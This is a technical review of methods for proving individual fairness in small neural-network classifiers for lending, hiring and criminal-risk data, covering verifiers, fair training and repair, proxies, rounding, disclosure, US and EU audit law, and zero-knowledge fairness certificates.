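The two German networks with more than 99% certified, GC4 and GC5, are the least accurate of their group, at 70.7% and 69.3%. About 70% of the people in that dataset are good credit risks, so a network that approved everyone would be about as accurate. In the bank data, about 88% of clients turned down the offer, and the eight bank networks are between 88.2% and 89.6% accurate. A network that gives nearly everybody the same label has a short decision boundary, so boxes can cover most of its domain however many inputs it has. Accuracy on real records can't prove that this happened, but this explanation fits the pattern better than input dimension does.

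*Correct-By-Construction* compares Fairify's performance on an untrained and a trained census network. The untrained network had 64, 32, 16, 8 and 4 neurons in its five hidden layers, tiny random weights and an accuracy of 75.4%, about what a constant answer would achieve on these data. Fairify proved it fair in all 16,000 regions in 38 minutes, or about 0.14 seconds per region. The trained network, AC7, also has 124 hidden neurons in five layers. After 178 minutes, Fairify had processed only 21 of its regions, at about eight and a half minutes each, finding counterexamples in 15 and leaving six undecided. Since the grid, the inputs and the number of neurons were the same, the difference must come from the weights AC7 had learned.

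### Whether the easy regions are typical

If verifiers do best where a network's answer is obvious, the certified share of a domain may be a poor guide to how fairly the network treats real applicants. Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026) provide a direct comparison in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, using networks from the Fairify and FairQuant studies. Before repairing the networks, they measured how many of the real records in each dataset had a counterpart with a different label, then did the same for 100,000 random points from the domain.

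| Data | Protected attribute | Unfair among real records | Unfair among random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census | Sex | 2.7% | 0.65% |
| Census | Race | 4.2% | 0.5% |
| Census | Age | 21.6% | 3.7% |
| COMPAS | Sex | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| COMPAS | Race | 8.8% | 2.7% |
| COMPAS | Age | 44.9% | 10.9% |
| German credit | Sex | 2.6% | 7.4% |
| German credit | Age | 2.9% | 8.8% |
| Bank marketing | Age | 1.1% | 6.7% |

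In the census data, real people were four to eight times as likely as random inputs to be treated unfairly. In the German and bank data, they were less likely than random inputs to be treated unfairly. A high certified share can therefore overstate fairness for real people in one dataset and understate it in another, and it is impossible to tell which from the share alone.

The same figures help to interpret what FairQuant leaves undecided. The census network appears to be AC1, since both studies give its accuracy as 85.24%. FairQuant left 9.3% of its domain undecided for sex, but only about 0.65% of random inputs were unfair, so more than nine tenths of the undecided part is fair. The German network matches GC1, with an accuracy of 72.67%. FairQuant left 67% of its domain undecided for age, while Ma and colleagues found 8.8% of random inputs unfair. These sampled estimates carry no guarantee,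 but an auditor can add them to the certificates with little extra computation. For race in COMPAS, the 2.7% that Ma and colleagues found by sampling is close to the 1.8% to 2.7% that FairQuant proved unfair in its seven networks, which is a useful outside check on those proofs.

### How far the benchmarks reach

Almost all of this evidence comes from four datasets: Adult, German credit, bank marketing and COMPAS. The networks are tiny by current standards, but this matters less than it seems for data of this kind. Urban and colleagues tried networks of up to 100 layers with 100 neurons each and found no gain in accuracy on the credit, COMPAS or census data. Kim and colleagues' 10,000-neuron COMPAS network is 72.5% accurate, while their 24-neuron network is 73.5% accurate. A lender whose data has a dozen attributes may have no reason to use a larger network. The results do not carry over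 to text or image models, which have far more inputs.

The developers of each tool also ran the main comparisons and chose the limits for both tools. Outside checks exist mostly for Fairify. When Kim and colleagues reran it, it found counterexamples in 19 of its 25 networks, the same number that Biswas and Rajan had reported. However, the protected attributes were partly different, and the 19 networks were not exactly the same. The AC7 run in *Correct-By-Construction* also confirms that Fairify works through the census grid slowly. The only outside check of Libra is the run by Xie and colleagues with default settings. Nobody seems to have repeated Libra's region-size experiment or FairQuant's certified shares on new data.

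Newer work has not yet filled the gap. Tumlin and colleagues describe their evaluations as demonstrations of feasibility. They do not compare their tool with FairSquare, Justicia or verifiers based on bounds because, they say, those mainly target probabilistic or group fairness. That is true of FairSquare and Justicia, but Libra checks individual fairness, and it and their tool could now be run on the same regions of the same network.

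## Training and repairing models so that more of them can be proved fair

Developers trained nearly all the networks in these comparisons for accuracy alone. A developer who still controls the training can instead aim for a model that a verifier can prove fair as a whole. If such a model is nearly as accurate, launching a new product with only a partial certificate is hard to justify.

### Starting from a fair network

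*Correct-By-Construction* presents a training method that starts from a network already proved fair and tries to keep it fair at every step. A network with all its weights at zero is fair because it gives everybody the same output, but it can hardly learn. The method therefore gives each weight a tiny random value, for instance plus or minus e⁻¹⁰ (about 0.00005), and has Fairify check the result. Besides the untrained census network described earlier, Fairify proved one such network fair over its whole domain for each of five other datasets, taking 2 to 15 minutes per network.

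Training then adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the error on the training records, as usual, except that the method first randomizes the protected attribute in each record. If the attribute has k values, the true one stays with probability

p = e^γ / (e^γ + k − 1)

and otherwise a random other value replaces it. With two values and γ = 0, p is one half, so the sex column becomes a series of coin flips.

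A model with a single weight on sex shows why this should work. Let the score be a·income + b·sex, with women coded as −1, men as +1, and b = 0 at the start. Each training record changes b by an amount proportional to sex, so a woman and a man with the same income and outcome change it equally in opposite directions. If a coin flip decides the sex in each record, the changes cancel on average and b stays at zero. The general theorem similarly requires that the changes to a larger network's weights for the different values of the protected attribute be equal or average out to zero.

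The changes only cancel on average, though. The experiments used batches of 64 records, and 64 coin flips come out exactly even about one time in ten, so b moves away from zero almost immediately. Later steps tend to push it back, because a random column can't help predict anything, but they don't hold it at exactly zero. When b isn't zero, some applicants very close to the approval limit can get a different label from their counterparts.

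The theorem therefore states only that the updated network "is expected to be individually fair". It also assumes very small steps, almost no random variation, and a single γ that satisfies an equation for every affected weight, though such a γ may not exist. Another bound limits the chance of a large change in one step. More samples reduce that chance but never to zero, and training takes thousands of steps. The proof also assumes that counterparts start with identical scores, whereas Fairify proves only that they get identical labels. The paper's final proposition nevertheless states that the trained network's fairness is guaranteed.

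*Correct-By-Construction* reports no verifier run on the trained networks, only tests on held-out records. Nobody in those records had a counterpart with a different label. This table gives one protected attribute per dataset:

| Data | Protected attribute | Unfair records, ordinary training | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | Race | 3.4% | 83.3% | 83.2% |
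| Bank marketing | Age | 15.8% | 89.0% | 88.5% |
| German credit | Sex | 13.0% | 75.5% | 75.0% |
| COMPAS | Race | 9.9% | 72.5% | 67.8% |
| Health | Sex | 35.9% | 80.7% | 80.7% |
| Law students | Sex | 74.4% | 84.4% | 84.4% |

Accuracy falls only slightly on every dataset except COMPAS. On the census data, the new network misclassified 98 people whom other methods classified correctly. All 98 had high incomes and should have received the positive label. There were no violations among 6,512 census records, so the unfair share of the population is below about 0.05% with 95% confidence. With only 200 German credit records, the upper bound is 1.5%.

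If a model doesn't take the protected attribute as an input, the whole model is provably fair for exact counterparts, who differ only in that attribute. This holds however the model was trained, although the other attributes may still reveal the protected one. The training method would be more valuable if its guarantee held for networks that take the protected attribute as an input. Training took only 2% longer than usual, and the method also worked on a network with 8.4 million weights, far too large for Fairify.

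### A fairness penalty followed by a proof

*CertiFair* uses training to make a proof easier and leaves the proof itself to a verifier. Training minimizes

(1 − λ)·(prediction error) + λ·(bound on the difference in output)

where bound propagation on two copies of the network supplies the second term, and λ sets how much fairness counts.

To keep the calculation simple, the bound covers every pair of people in the domain, not only similar ones. A bound of zero would prove the network fair without any further check, but it is possible only if the network gives everybody the same output. A useful network therefore has a bound above zero, and only the verifier can certify that it is fair.

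*CertiFair*'s verifier is sound and complete. It checks one region for each combination of the categorical attributes, and the certified share is the share of regions without a counterexample. These are the results for exact counterparts on networks with two layers of 20 or 30 neurons:

| Data | Accuracy, no penalty | Accuracy, with penalty | Certified share, no penalty | Certified share, with penalty |
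|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 84.6% | 82.3% | 1.8% | 97.9% |
| German credit | 75.3% | 72.7% | 14.8% | 92.6% |
| COMPAS | 68.3% | 65.1% | 47.2% | 100% |
| Law students | 87.6% | 84.9% | 34.2% | 70.1% |

The certified share increased greatly while accuracy fell by two or three points, but only the COMPAS network was proved fair as a whole. The census network still gave 18% of people the positive label, compared with 21% before, so it had not simply learned to give everyone the negative label. For the law students, a penalty on differences around the training records worked better, with a certified share of 86%.

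Raising the certified share from nearly 100% to 100% can substantially reduce accuracy. In runs on the German data that also allowed small differences in the numerical attributes, raising λ from 0.0007 to 0.02 increased the certified share from 14% to 99%, while accuracy fell from 75.0% to 72.6%. Raising λ to 0.05 certified the last 1% but reduced accuracy to 66.3%, below the roughly 70% that approving everyone would achieve. The test set had only 300 people, so small differences in accuracy mean little, but a six-point drop is less likely to be due to chance, and a partial certificate would be the better choice here.

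On the census data, a network reached 100% under the same stricter requirement and was still 82.3% accurate. Such a network must base its decisions only on the categorical attributes, by the chain argument.

### Repairing a network from a hundred examples

A lender may want to fix a model already in use without retraining it from scratch. ProF, the repair tool of Ma and colleagues, starts from 100 random training records. On average, the original networks treated 9% of these unfairly. For each record x, the set S(x) contains everyone similar to x, meaning x's counterparts and, under ε-fairness, anyone else within the tolerances.

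The repair has two steps. The first aims to give similar people similar features, which are the outputs of the last hidden layer. Bound propagation gives a lower and an upper limit for each feature over all of S(x), and ProF adjusts the earlier layers in 200 training steps to narrow these ranges. To preserve accuracy, the objective also includes the prediction error on up to 500 training records.

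Narrow ranges don't guarantee equal labels, so the second step changes the last layer. A mixed-integer program looks for the smallest change in the weights such that, for every set S(x),

lowest possible score ≥ 0, or highest possible score < 0

Each record has a binary variable that selects which of the two conditions must hold, so the number of these variables depends on the number of records, not on the size of the network.

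The solver must choose the weights while allowing for the worst combination of features, and the problem is not linear because it multiplies these two unknowns. Ma and colleagues solve this with duality, a standard result about linear programs. The solver searches for multipliers that prove a limit on the score, instead of searching for the worst features. The new weights and the multipliers appear only in linear conditions, and any multipliers that satisfy these conditions give a valid limit.

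Tighter bounds allow a gentler repair. In Ma and colleagues' example, the protected attribute x₁ runs from 0 to 8, another attribute x₂ may vary between −1 and 1, and the network calculates

y = 1 − 0.1·max(0, x₁ + 6x₂) − 0.1·max(0, x₁ − 6x₂)

The output is 0.2 at x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 0 but −0.6 at x₁ = 8 and x₂ = 1, so similar people get different labels. Each neuron can reach 14, so plain intervals bound their sum at 28. With that bound, both output weights would have to shrink from −0.1 to about −0.036 to keep y from going below zero. Symbolic bounds limit the sum to 19.6, so shrinking the weights to −0.051 is enough. The true maximum is 16, which would allow weights of −0.0625.

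### What ProF proves and what it only improves

ProF's proof covers only the 100 sets. If sex is the protected attribute and there are no tolerances, those sets contain 200 people in total, few enough to check without a proof.

Outside these sets, the evidence comes from measurement. Averaged over nine combinations of dataset and protected attribute, the share of unfair records in the full datasets fell from 10.56% to 0.43%, a reduction of 95.9%. Among 100,000 random points from the input space, it fell from 4.79% to 0.33%, a reduction of 93.2%. The best earlier repair method achieved reductions of 71% and 73%. ProF's reductions were measured on samples, so neither is a certified share. Ma and colleagues don't report running a verifier such as FairQuant on the rest of the domain. Doing so would show whether repair also makes networks easier to certify.

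Random samples also miss some of the violations that remain after the repair. Four testing tools that search for violations found, on average, 5% to 16% as many after the repair as before. For race in the census data, one of the tools found 74% as many.

The repair lowered accuracy by 2.3 percentage points on average and took 18 seconds. On the German data, the repaired networks had no violations in either sample, for sex or for age, but both were 69.7% accurate. Approving everyone would give about the same accuracy, so the repair may have removed the unfairness by removing most of the distinctions the networks made between applicants.

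### Finding violations by their slope

In *REGLO*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2024) first look for unfair parts of the input space and then repair them. For fairness, they require that the model's outputs for two similar people differ by no more than a limit ε. If a pair violates this requirement, the gradient of the output must exceed ε/D somewhere on the straight line between the two people, where D is the largest allowed distance between similar people.

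In the lender's classifier, for example, a man with education 2 scores 4 points more than his female counterpart, so the score must have a slope of at least 4 somewhere between sex = 0 and sex = 1. The score is flat up to sex = 2/3, where the neuron switches on, and then rises with a slope of 12. No applicant has a sex of 2/3, but the formula is defined there, and searching for one steep point is easier than searching for two people. But a steep slope doesn't prove a violation. If the lender allowed a difference of 5 points, a search for slopes above 5 would flag this pair even though their difference of 4 is acceptable.

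A ReLU network has the same slope throughout each of its linear pieces, so a mixed-integer program can find the steepest piece, exclude it and look for the next. REGLO then makes the smallest change to the last layer that provably brings the flagged pieces within the limit. This can create steep pieces elsewhere, so the search and repair repeat until no piece is too steep. Fu and colleagues prove that the process always ends with a network that meets the requirement. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the repaired network is useful, because setting all the last-layer weights to zero would also meet the requirement by giving everyone the same output.

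In their fairness experiment, on age bias in the German credit data, Fu and colleagues used only part of the procedure. They found suspicious areas by random sampling and repaired 30 of them. An attack that searches for large differences found violations in 75.5% of sampled pairs before the repair and 0.0% afterwards, while accuracy fell only from 76.6% to 75.6%. But the largest difference the attack found after the repair was still 0.028, above the limit of 0.01, so at least one violation remained and the zero must be rounded. The proved upper bound on the difference fell from 12.5 to 0.29, which is also above the limit.

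Fu and colleagues also compare their result with *CertiFair*, and say its networks have counterexamples in 4.94% and 13.59% of randomly sampled pairs. These figures equal 100% minus *CertiFair*'s certified shares of 95.06% and 86.41%, so they appear to be the shares of regions without a certificate. A region can lack a certificate because of a single unfair pair, so the comparison makes *CertiFair* look worse than it is.

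### Small verifiable networks that take the easy cases

A system can also use a partial certificate while it runs, by deciding the certified cases automatically and taking more care with the rest. Brassart and Simon (2025), in *Towards a Partial Coverage of Neural Network Explanations Using Approximation Networks*, build such a system from a large network and one or more small ones. All of them answer 0 for "no" or 1 for "yes", and the final decision is the maximum:

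f(x) = max(g₁(x), …, gₙ(x), F(x))

Here g₁ to gₙ are the small networks and F is the large one, so a single "yes" from any network settles the case.

Suppose a verifier has proved that g₁ is individually fair, and g₁ approves a woman. Then g₁ must also approve her male counterpart, so the maximum is 1 for both, whatever the large network outputs. Her approval is therefore certified even if F is unfair. If every small network is fair and none approves her, none approves her counterpart either. The large network then determines both decisions, which may differ.

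The small networks have binary inputs and neurons, so a program can convert each one into a decision diagram, a compact chart of yes-or-no questions. On such a diagram, a program can quickly check whether sex ever affects the answer. Training the small networks first and the large one afterwards gave these results:

| Data | "Yes" decisions covered, one small network | "Yes" decisions covered, three small networks | F1, combined system | F1, ordinary network | F1, random forest |
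|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 94% | 97% | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| COMPAS | 75% | 87% | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Titanic passengers | 80% | 95% | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Diabetes | 87% | 97% | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |

Coverage here is the share of the system's correct "yes" decisions that a small network also reached. F1 measures accuracy by combining missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1. The combined system had three small networks and was never more than 0.04 behind the better alternative.

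Higher coverage also brings more wrong approvals, because the large network can't reverse an approval by a small one. On COMPAS, a single small network gave a "yes" to 28% of the people who should have got a "no", and three small networks together gave a "yes" to 36%. Brassart and Simon reduce these errors by penalizing them more heavily in training, but if the penalty is too heavy, the system refuses nearly everyone.

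The percentages show how many decisions a verifier could certify if the small networks were fair. Brassart and Simon report no fairness check on them, and even converting them to diagrams may be infeasible. Converting a network with ten hidden neurons took 0.2 seconds with 10 inputs and 45 minutes with 25, and the census data have 113 binary inputs. More fundamentally, the maximum rule never certifies a "no", so every refusal depends on the unverified network, and refused applicants are the most likely to complain.

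### Sending uncertified cases to people

Brassart and Simon propose flagging the uncovered cases for human review. A lender could do the same with applicants outside the certified regions. Attributes other than sex would decide who goes to a reviewer, since each region contains both members of every pair. In the earlier example, the uncertified regions held 40% of the lender's applicants, all with middling incomes and no degree. These people would wait for a reviewer while everyone with a degree got an immediate answer. If women were more common in that group than among the other applicants, they would wait more often than men.

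*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found that letting classifiers abstain when their confidence is low raises average accuracy but can widen existing differences between groups, and in some cases lowers accuracy for the worst-off group. Models that were about equally accurate for all groups before abstaining largely avoided the problem. Verifiers also tend to succeed where the answer is obvious, so routing cases according to whether they are covered by a fairness certificate may have a similar effect, but nobody seems to have measured it.

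Human review may not remove the unfairness either. In an experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made decisions with advice from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination. EU Policy Lab (2025), in an account of the same study, adds that human oversight may perpetuate discrimination. If the lender forwards the classifier's recommendation with each uncertified case, its reviewers may approve the unfair recommendations.

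For exact counterparts, the lender can reduce the number of reviews by running the classifier on each uncertified applicant and their counterpart. If the labels agree, sex made no difference and no review is needed. In the lender's example, this could reduce the share sent to a reviewer from 40% to 19.2%. The reviewer can also see the reason for the review, for instance that the classifier would have approved the same person as a man.

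Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers*, also give reviewers a reason, but take it from statistics instead of counterparts. Their system, IFAC, looks for groups that the classifier seems to disadvantage, such as Black people with a master's degree, and then compares a person in such a group with similar people in the data. If a prediction seems unfair but is confident, IFAC sends it to a reviewer with this evidence. If it seems unfair and is uncertain, IFAC reverses it without review. Lenders and colleagues reason that such predictions are probably wrong anyway, but a reversal based on statistics carries no proof.

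The maximum rule would remove the need for review. If the lender approves everyone whom the classifier would approve under either sex, both members of every pair get the same label, which proves individual fairness for the whole model. The 96 women whom the lender's classifier refuses because of their sex would get their loans, but the lender would have to accept the extra credit risk. The rule does not help with ε-fairness, where there may be too many similar people to check one by one.

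## What a proof says about discrimination in real decisions

### Discrimination through other attributes

A lender that removes sex from its model's inputs gets a fairness certificate for the whole domain without running a verifier, but the model can still discriminate through a proxy, an attribute closely linked to the protected one, such as postcode for race. Suppose the lender removes sex from its classifier but adds a bonus for manual workers:

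score = income + 5·education − 60 + b, where b = 12 for manual workers and 0 for everyone else

At each level of education, there are now 12 incomes at which only manual workers get the loan. If 40% of the men with these incomes but only 5% of the women do manual work, the lender approves 40% of these men and 5% of these women.

US law distinguishes disparate treatment, in which a decision depends on the protected attribute itself, from disparate impact, in which a rule that doesn't use the attribute still disadvantages one group. A certificate of individual fairness is evidence only against disparate treatment.

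Urban and colleagues give three reasons why removing the protected attribute is not enough. A network can pick up race from ZIP codes or sex from first names. It may be less accurate for women if the training data contain few of them. And some decisions need the attribute, for instance when a lender may consider age only above a certain threshold.

They handle proxies by having the verifier treat the proxy as a protected attribute. If the second input in Libra's credit example were ZIP code instead of age, Libra would find the loan amounts for which ZIP code affects the decision. For the lender's new classifier, the user would choose occupation. Each applicant then has three counterparts, and the label depends on occupation for 60 of the 500 combinations of income and education, or 12%.

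This works only if the user knows what the proxies are and believes they should have no effect. A ban on any effect is often too strict. Urban and colleagues also checked whether the number of prior offences affects COMPAS networks' predictions for white defendants. It did over a median of 3.0% of the domain for networks trained on fair data and 4.2% for those trained on race-biased data. Most people would consider prior offences relevant to the risk of reoffending, so this dependence is not in itself evidence of discrimination.

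Benussi and colleagues learn a similarity measure from data, so they don't need a list of proxies, but they do need records of people's race or sex, and they assume that a simple model can find the proxies. The measure can also discard useful information. If income helps to predict sex, the measure will treat some people with quite different incomes as similar, even though income matters for repaying a loan.

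A causal model describes how the protected attribute influences other attributes, for example that sex affects occupation and occupation affects income. Under such a model, the saleswoman's counterpart is the person she would have been as a man, perhaps a manual worker with a higher income. A verifier could also compare the labels of such pairs, but the result would depend on the model's assumptions about cause and effect, which applicant records usually can't confirm. Someone would also have to decide which influences are acceptable, for example whether a lender may reward higher pay that is partly due to sex.

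Training can reduce a network's reliance on proxies as well. In *Provable Fairness for Neural Network Models using Formal Verification*, adding training examples near the points where a change of race would flip the decision greatly reduced the gap between the groups, but shuffling the race column did not. But the paper's verification method works only when each group can be expressed as a region of the input space, so it can't directly measure bias against a group that the inputs don't record.

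### Applicants who cannot exist

A box covering ages 18 to 67 and 0 to 49 years of work includes 18-year-olds with 30 years of work. If nobody starts work before 18, only 1,275 of the box's 2,500 combinations are possible, or 51%. The impossible applicants can't make a certificate false, because a proof for the whole box covers everyone in it who could exist. But they can prevent a certificate, since a single impossible person with an unfair label is a counterexample.

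They also distort the certified share. Suppose a verifier certifies 90% of the combinations in this domain. If the other 250 are all impossible, it has certified every possible applicant. If they are all possible, it has certified only 1,025 of 1,275, or 80%. In general, if a share q of the domain is possible and a share s has no certificate, the certified share of possible applicants is at least

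1 − s/q

and it can be as high as 100% if s is no larger than 1 − q. With more attributes, q can be far smaller than one half. If only 10% of the domain is possible, a certified share of 90% is compatible with certifying all possible applicants or none of them.

A user can exclude impossible applicants by adding constraints. A solver accepts the rule

years of work ≤ age − 18

as one more linear condition, and any counterexample it finds then satisfies the rule. Verifiers based on bounds work with boxes, so they can't follow a diagonal limit exactly. They can still discard boxes that contain only impossible people, such as those aged 18 to 27 with 10 or more years of work.

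Categorical attributes also need constraints. A network often represents occupation with one input per category, set to 1 for the person's own occupation and 0 for the rest. If a verifier lets each input vary freely between 0 and 1, it includes people who have every occupation at once. *Provable Fairness for Neural Network Models using Formal Verification* avoids this by checking each valid combination of categories separately, but 11 attributes with ten categories each would give 10¹¹ combinations.

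Constraints can also exclude too much. In the Adult census data, the "relationship" attribute includes "husband" and "wife". Changing only a husband's sex gives a female husband, which hardly ever occurs in the data. A rule that forbids this combination leaves husbands without counterparts, so the model passes for all of them without any comparison. A wife would be a better counterpart for a husband, but this requires changing both attributes together.

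Real applications can also break a constraint that seems obvious, for example because the applicant started work at 16 or typed the wrong age. The certificate doesn't cover these applications, but the classifier will still decide them unless the lender's software checks the same constraints and sends any application that breaks one to a person.

### Flattering regions and what to disclose

Whoever runs the verifier also chooses the domain and the regions, and can choose ones that make the model look good. The original lender's classifier is fair for 95.2% of pairs when incomes run from 1 to 100. Raising the upper limit to 1,000 changes no applicant's decision, but it increases the fair share to 99.5% because the same 96 unfair pairs are now counted in a domain of 20,000.

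The percentage of regions certified is even easier to manipulate. In the earlier example with four regions, the verifier certified only one, the region with all the degree holders. If the lender cuts that region into 100 pieces, one for each income, it can report that 100 of 103 regions are certified, or 97%.

A regulator could prevent this by setting the domain before the verifier runs. Otherwise, the certificate should contain enough information for an outsider to repeat the calculation:

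| What to disclose | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Property, protected attributes and tolerances | A certificate for sex does not cover race or age |
| Domain and constraints | A wider domain can raise the fair share without changing any decision |
| Limits of each region and the answer for it | Applicants can look up whether a certificate covers them |
| Undecided share and known counterexamples | A list of certified regions alone hides both |
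| Weighting of the shares | Shares of the domain and of the population can differ greatly |
| Preprocessing | Steps before the classifier can introduce unfairness |
| Model version, with a digital fingerprint of the weights | A retrained model needs a new certificate |
| Verifier, settings and type of arithmetic | Someone else can rerun the analysis and check for rounding errors |

Libra already produces part of this record. It returns the regions it completed, the areas where it found bias, the regions it excluded, and the share of the domain it analyzed.

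Most verifiers start from the numbers that enter the network, so preprocessing is easy to overlook. Suppose the lender fills in missing incomes with the average for the applicant's sex. A woman and a man who both leave the field blank are then assigned different incomes, and possibly get different decisions, even if the classifier is provably fair. The lender can address this by using one average for everybody, or by including preprocessing in the formula the verifier checks.

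### Rounding in the deployed program

The rounding that proofs like Libra's leave out can change a decision. Single precision, a common format for neural networks, can't represent every whole number above 16,777,216. Suppose a program calculates

score = 16,777,216·sex + 1 − 16,777,216·sex

from left to right. In exact arithmetic, the score is 1 for everyone, so the classifier is fair. For a woman, the program also gets 1 and approves the loan. For a man, it first calculates 16,777,216 + 1, rounds the result back down to 16,777,216, and ends up with a score of 0, which means refusal.

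Trained networks rarely have weights this large. Rounding errors are usually tiny compared with the scores, so they change decisions only for applicants very close to the approval limit. But a certificate is supposed to hold for every applicant in the region, including those. Rounding may also explain HyFair's contradictory results for the bank network BM7.

There are several remedies:

- A verifier based on bounds can round its limits outward, as ReluDiff does.
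- If the program's rounding error is at most e, the verifier can certify a region only if all scores are more than e above the limit or more than e below it. This adds little work, but applicants very close to the limit stay undecided.
- An auditor can run the deployed program itself on any counterexample, to check that the violation isn't due to rounding in the verifier.

Rounding causes no such difference if the classifier doesn't use the protected attribute. The program then performs the same operations on the same numbers for both counterparts, as long as it runs on the same hardware and adds the numbers in the same order.

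### What audit laws require

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers automated tools that employers use to screen candidates for jobs or promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if it has had an independent bias audit within the past year and a summary of the results is public. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

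The law defines a bias audit as an impartial evaluation that includes a test for disparate impact. The rules of the City of New York, in force since May 2023, specify the calculation for tools that select candidates:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

The auditor calculates this ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of them. In the city's example, a tool selects 667 of 1,390 men and 555 of 1,181 women, which gives women a ratio of 0.979. The tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives them the lowest ratio, 0.789. One more selection would have raised their ratio to about 0.90, so the ratio is not very informative for such a small group. The auditor may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

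Neither the law nor the audit rule mentions formal proof, and neither sets a minimum ratio. The definition of a bias audit allows more than the required tests, so an auditor could add a certificate of individual fairness but couldn't submit it in place of the ratios. A certified classifier can also have a low impact ratio. The earlier rule that approves everyone with an income above 50, for example, has a certificate for the whole domain, but its impact ratio is 0.45 because it approves 69% of men and 31% of women.

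The audits normally use historical data about real candidates. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York City Issues Final Rule on AI Bias Audit Law* (2023), employers can use test data if there isn't enough historical data. A certificate could be most useful for a new tool, because it doesn't depend on data about past applicants. However, DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller called enforcement of the law "ineffective" in December 2025, citing problems with complaint handling and inaccurate compliance reviews.

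The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, classifies most systems for assessing creditworthiness or screening job applicants as high-risk. Article 10 requires their providers to examine the training, validation and test data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take measures against them. Article 9 requires tests against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance. Neither article mentions formal verification or prescribes a formula like New York's impact ratio. In May 2026, EU negotiators reached a political agreement to delay parts of the Act (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026).

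Colorado passed a broader AI law in 2024 but replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. The new law drops the requirement that developers and users take care to avoid algorithmic discrimination, according to Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026). It applies to decisions from January 1, 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that a legal challenge by x.AI could delay it.

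The new Colorado law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers credit, hiring, housing and other important decisions. Developers must document each system's intended uses, training data and known limitations, and keep records that include version identifiers and changelogs. Companies that use a system must tell people about it. After an unfavorable decision, they must explain the system's role within 30 days and offer a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the authority to overrule the system and must not follow its output by default.

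The law doesn't require a bias audit, a test or a proof. Complying with the law is no defense against a claim under other laws, and developers and users can still be liable under the state's anti-discrimination laws. A certificate might help a company show that it took reasonable care. Goodwin expects businesses to rely on governance frameworks and standards for that purpose but doesn't mention formal verification.

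### Certificates for a secret model

Colorado's law lets companies keep their model weights secret, so an outside auditor can't run most verifiers of individual fairness without the company's cooperation. The company could run a verifier itself and publish the result, but outsiders couldn't tell whether it had checked the model it actually uses.

Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *FairProof*, address this with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing the secret information behind it. FairProof works as follows:

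1. Before using the model, the lender publishes a commitment, a short code calculated from the weights. The code reveals nothing about the weights, but the lender can't later pretend that it belongs to different ones.
2. An applicant submits their data and receives a decision, a number ε and a proof.
3. The applicant's computer checks the proof against the commitment. If the check succeeds, the committed model made the decision, and everyone within a distance ε of the applicant gets the same label, regardless of the protected attribute.

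The commitment also prevents the lender from secretly using different models for different people, provided applicants check their proofs against the same code.

To find ε, FairProof fixes the protected attribute at each of its values and, for each one, searches outward from the applicant through the network's linear pieces until it reaches the decision boundary. The smallest of the resulting distances is ε. Suppose only income can vary, and a woman without schooling applies to the original lender with an income of 70. The limit is 60 for women and 48 for men, so the distances are 10 and 22, and ε is 10. If her income were 55, the lender would refuse her and approve an otherwise identical man, so ε would be zero.

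FairProof measures the distance to the flat surface that contains each part of the boundary, rather than to the part itself. This distance is never larger than the exact one and is much easier to prove, so the reported ε is a safe underestimate. As with FairNNV's score, a low value can simply mean that the applicant is close to the decision boundary. The distance gives equal weight to all the standardized unprotected attributes, although an expert could choose other weights.

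Yadav and colleagues tested FairProof on networks with two hidden layers and six to ten hidden neurons in total. On the German credit data, generating a certificate took an average of 1.17 minutes per person. The certificate was 43.5 kilobytes and took seconds to check. But FairProof must first list all the network's linear pieces, whose number can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. For large networks, Yadav and colleagues suggest verifying only the final layers, which would leave the earlier layers unchecked.

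*Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum et al., August 2026) presented PANDA, a system that handles much larger networks. PANDA uses bound propagation instead of searching through the linear pieces. The company calculates the bounds in the ordinary way, then proves in zero knowledge that they satisfy the required conditions, which takes less computation than proving every step. For a network with 2.9 million parameters, generating a proof took about four minutes and checking it took ten seconds.

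That network recognizes handwritten digits, and the proof concerned robustness to small changes in an image. Zhong and colleagues tested only one network from fairness research, FairProof's census network with ten hidden neurons, and ran a single test on it. PANDA generated the proof in 35 seconds, about half of FairProof's time, but its proof was larger and took longer to check. The tested version also used simpler cryptographic methods that don't fully hide the weights. Zhong and colleagues estimate that hiding them fully would increase the time by only a small factor.

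PANDA also has a rounding problem, because cryptographic proofs work with whole numbers and it must scale and round the weights and bounds. This changed the results by at most 0.03% on the digit networks with ReLU neurons, but by 12.6% on the census network, where the rounding was coarser. The proof shows that the rounded bounds satisfy the conditions, but doesn't guarantee the same for the original floating-point model. Zhong and colleagues note that Azkaban, another recent system, accounts for rounding in its guarantee, although its proofs are larger and take longer to generate.

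*FairZK* (2025) calculates a fairness bound from the model's weights and summary information about the inputs, without using a specific dataset. It generated a proof for a model with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds. Zhong and colleagues describe the property it proves as a global form of fairness that relies on aggregate statistics, so the proof can't replace a certificate for an individual person.

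None of these systems checks whether the lender entered the applicant's data correctly or followed the model's decision. An applicant can check the data if the lender sends a copy of the inputs with the certificate.

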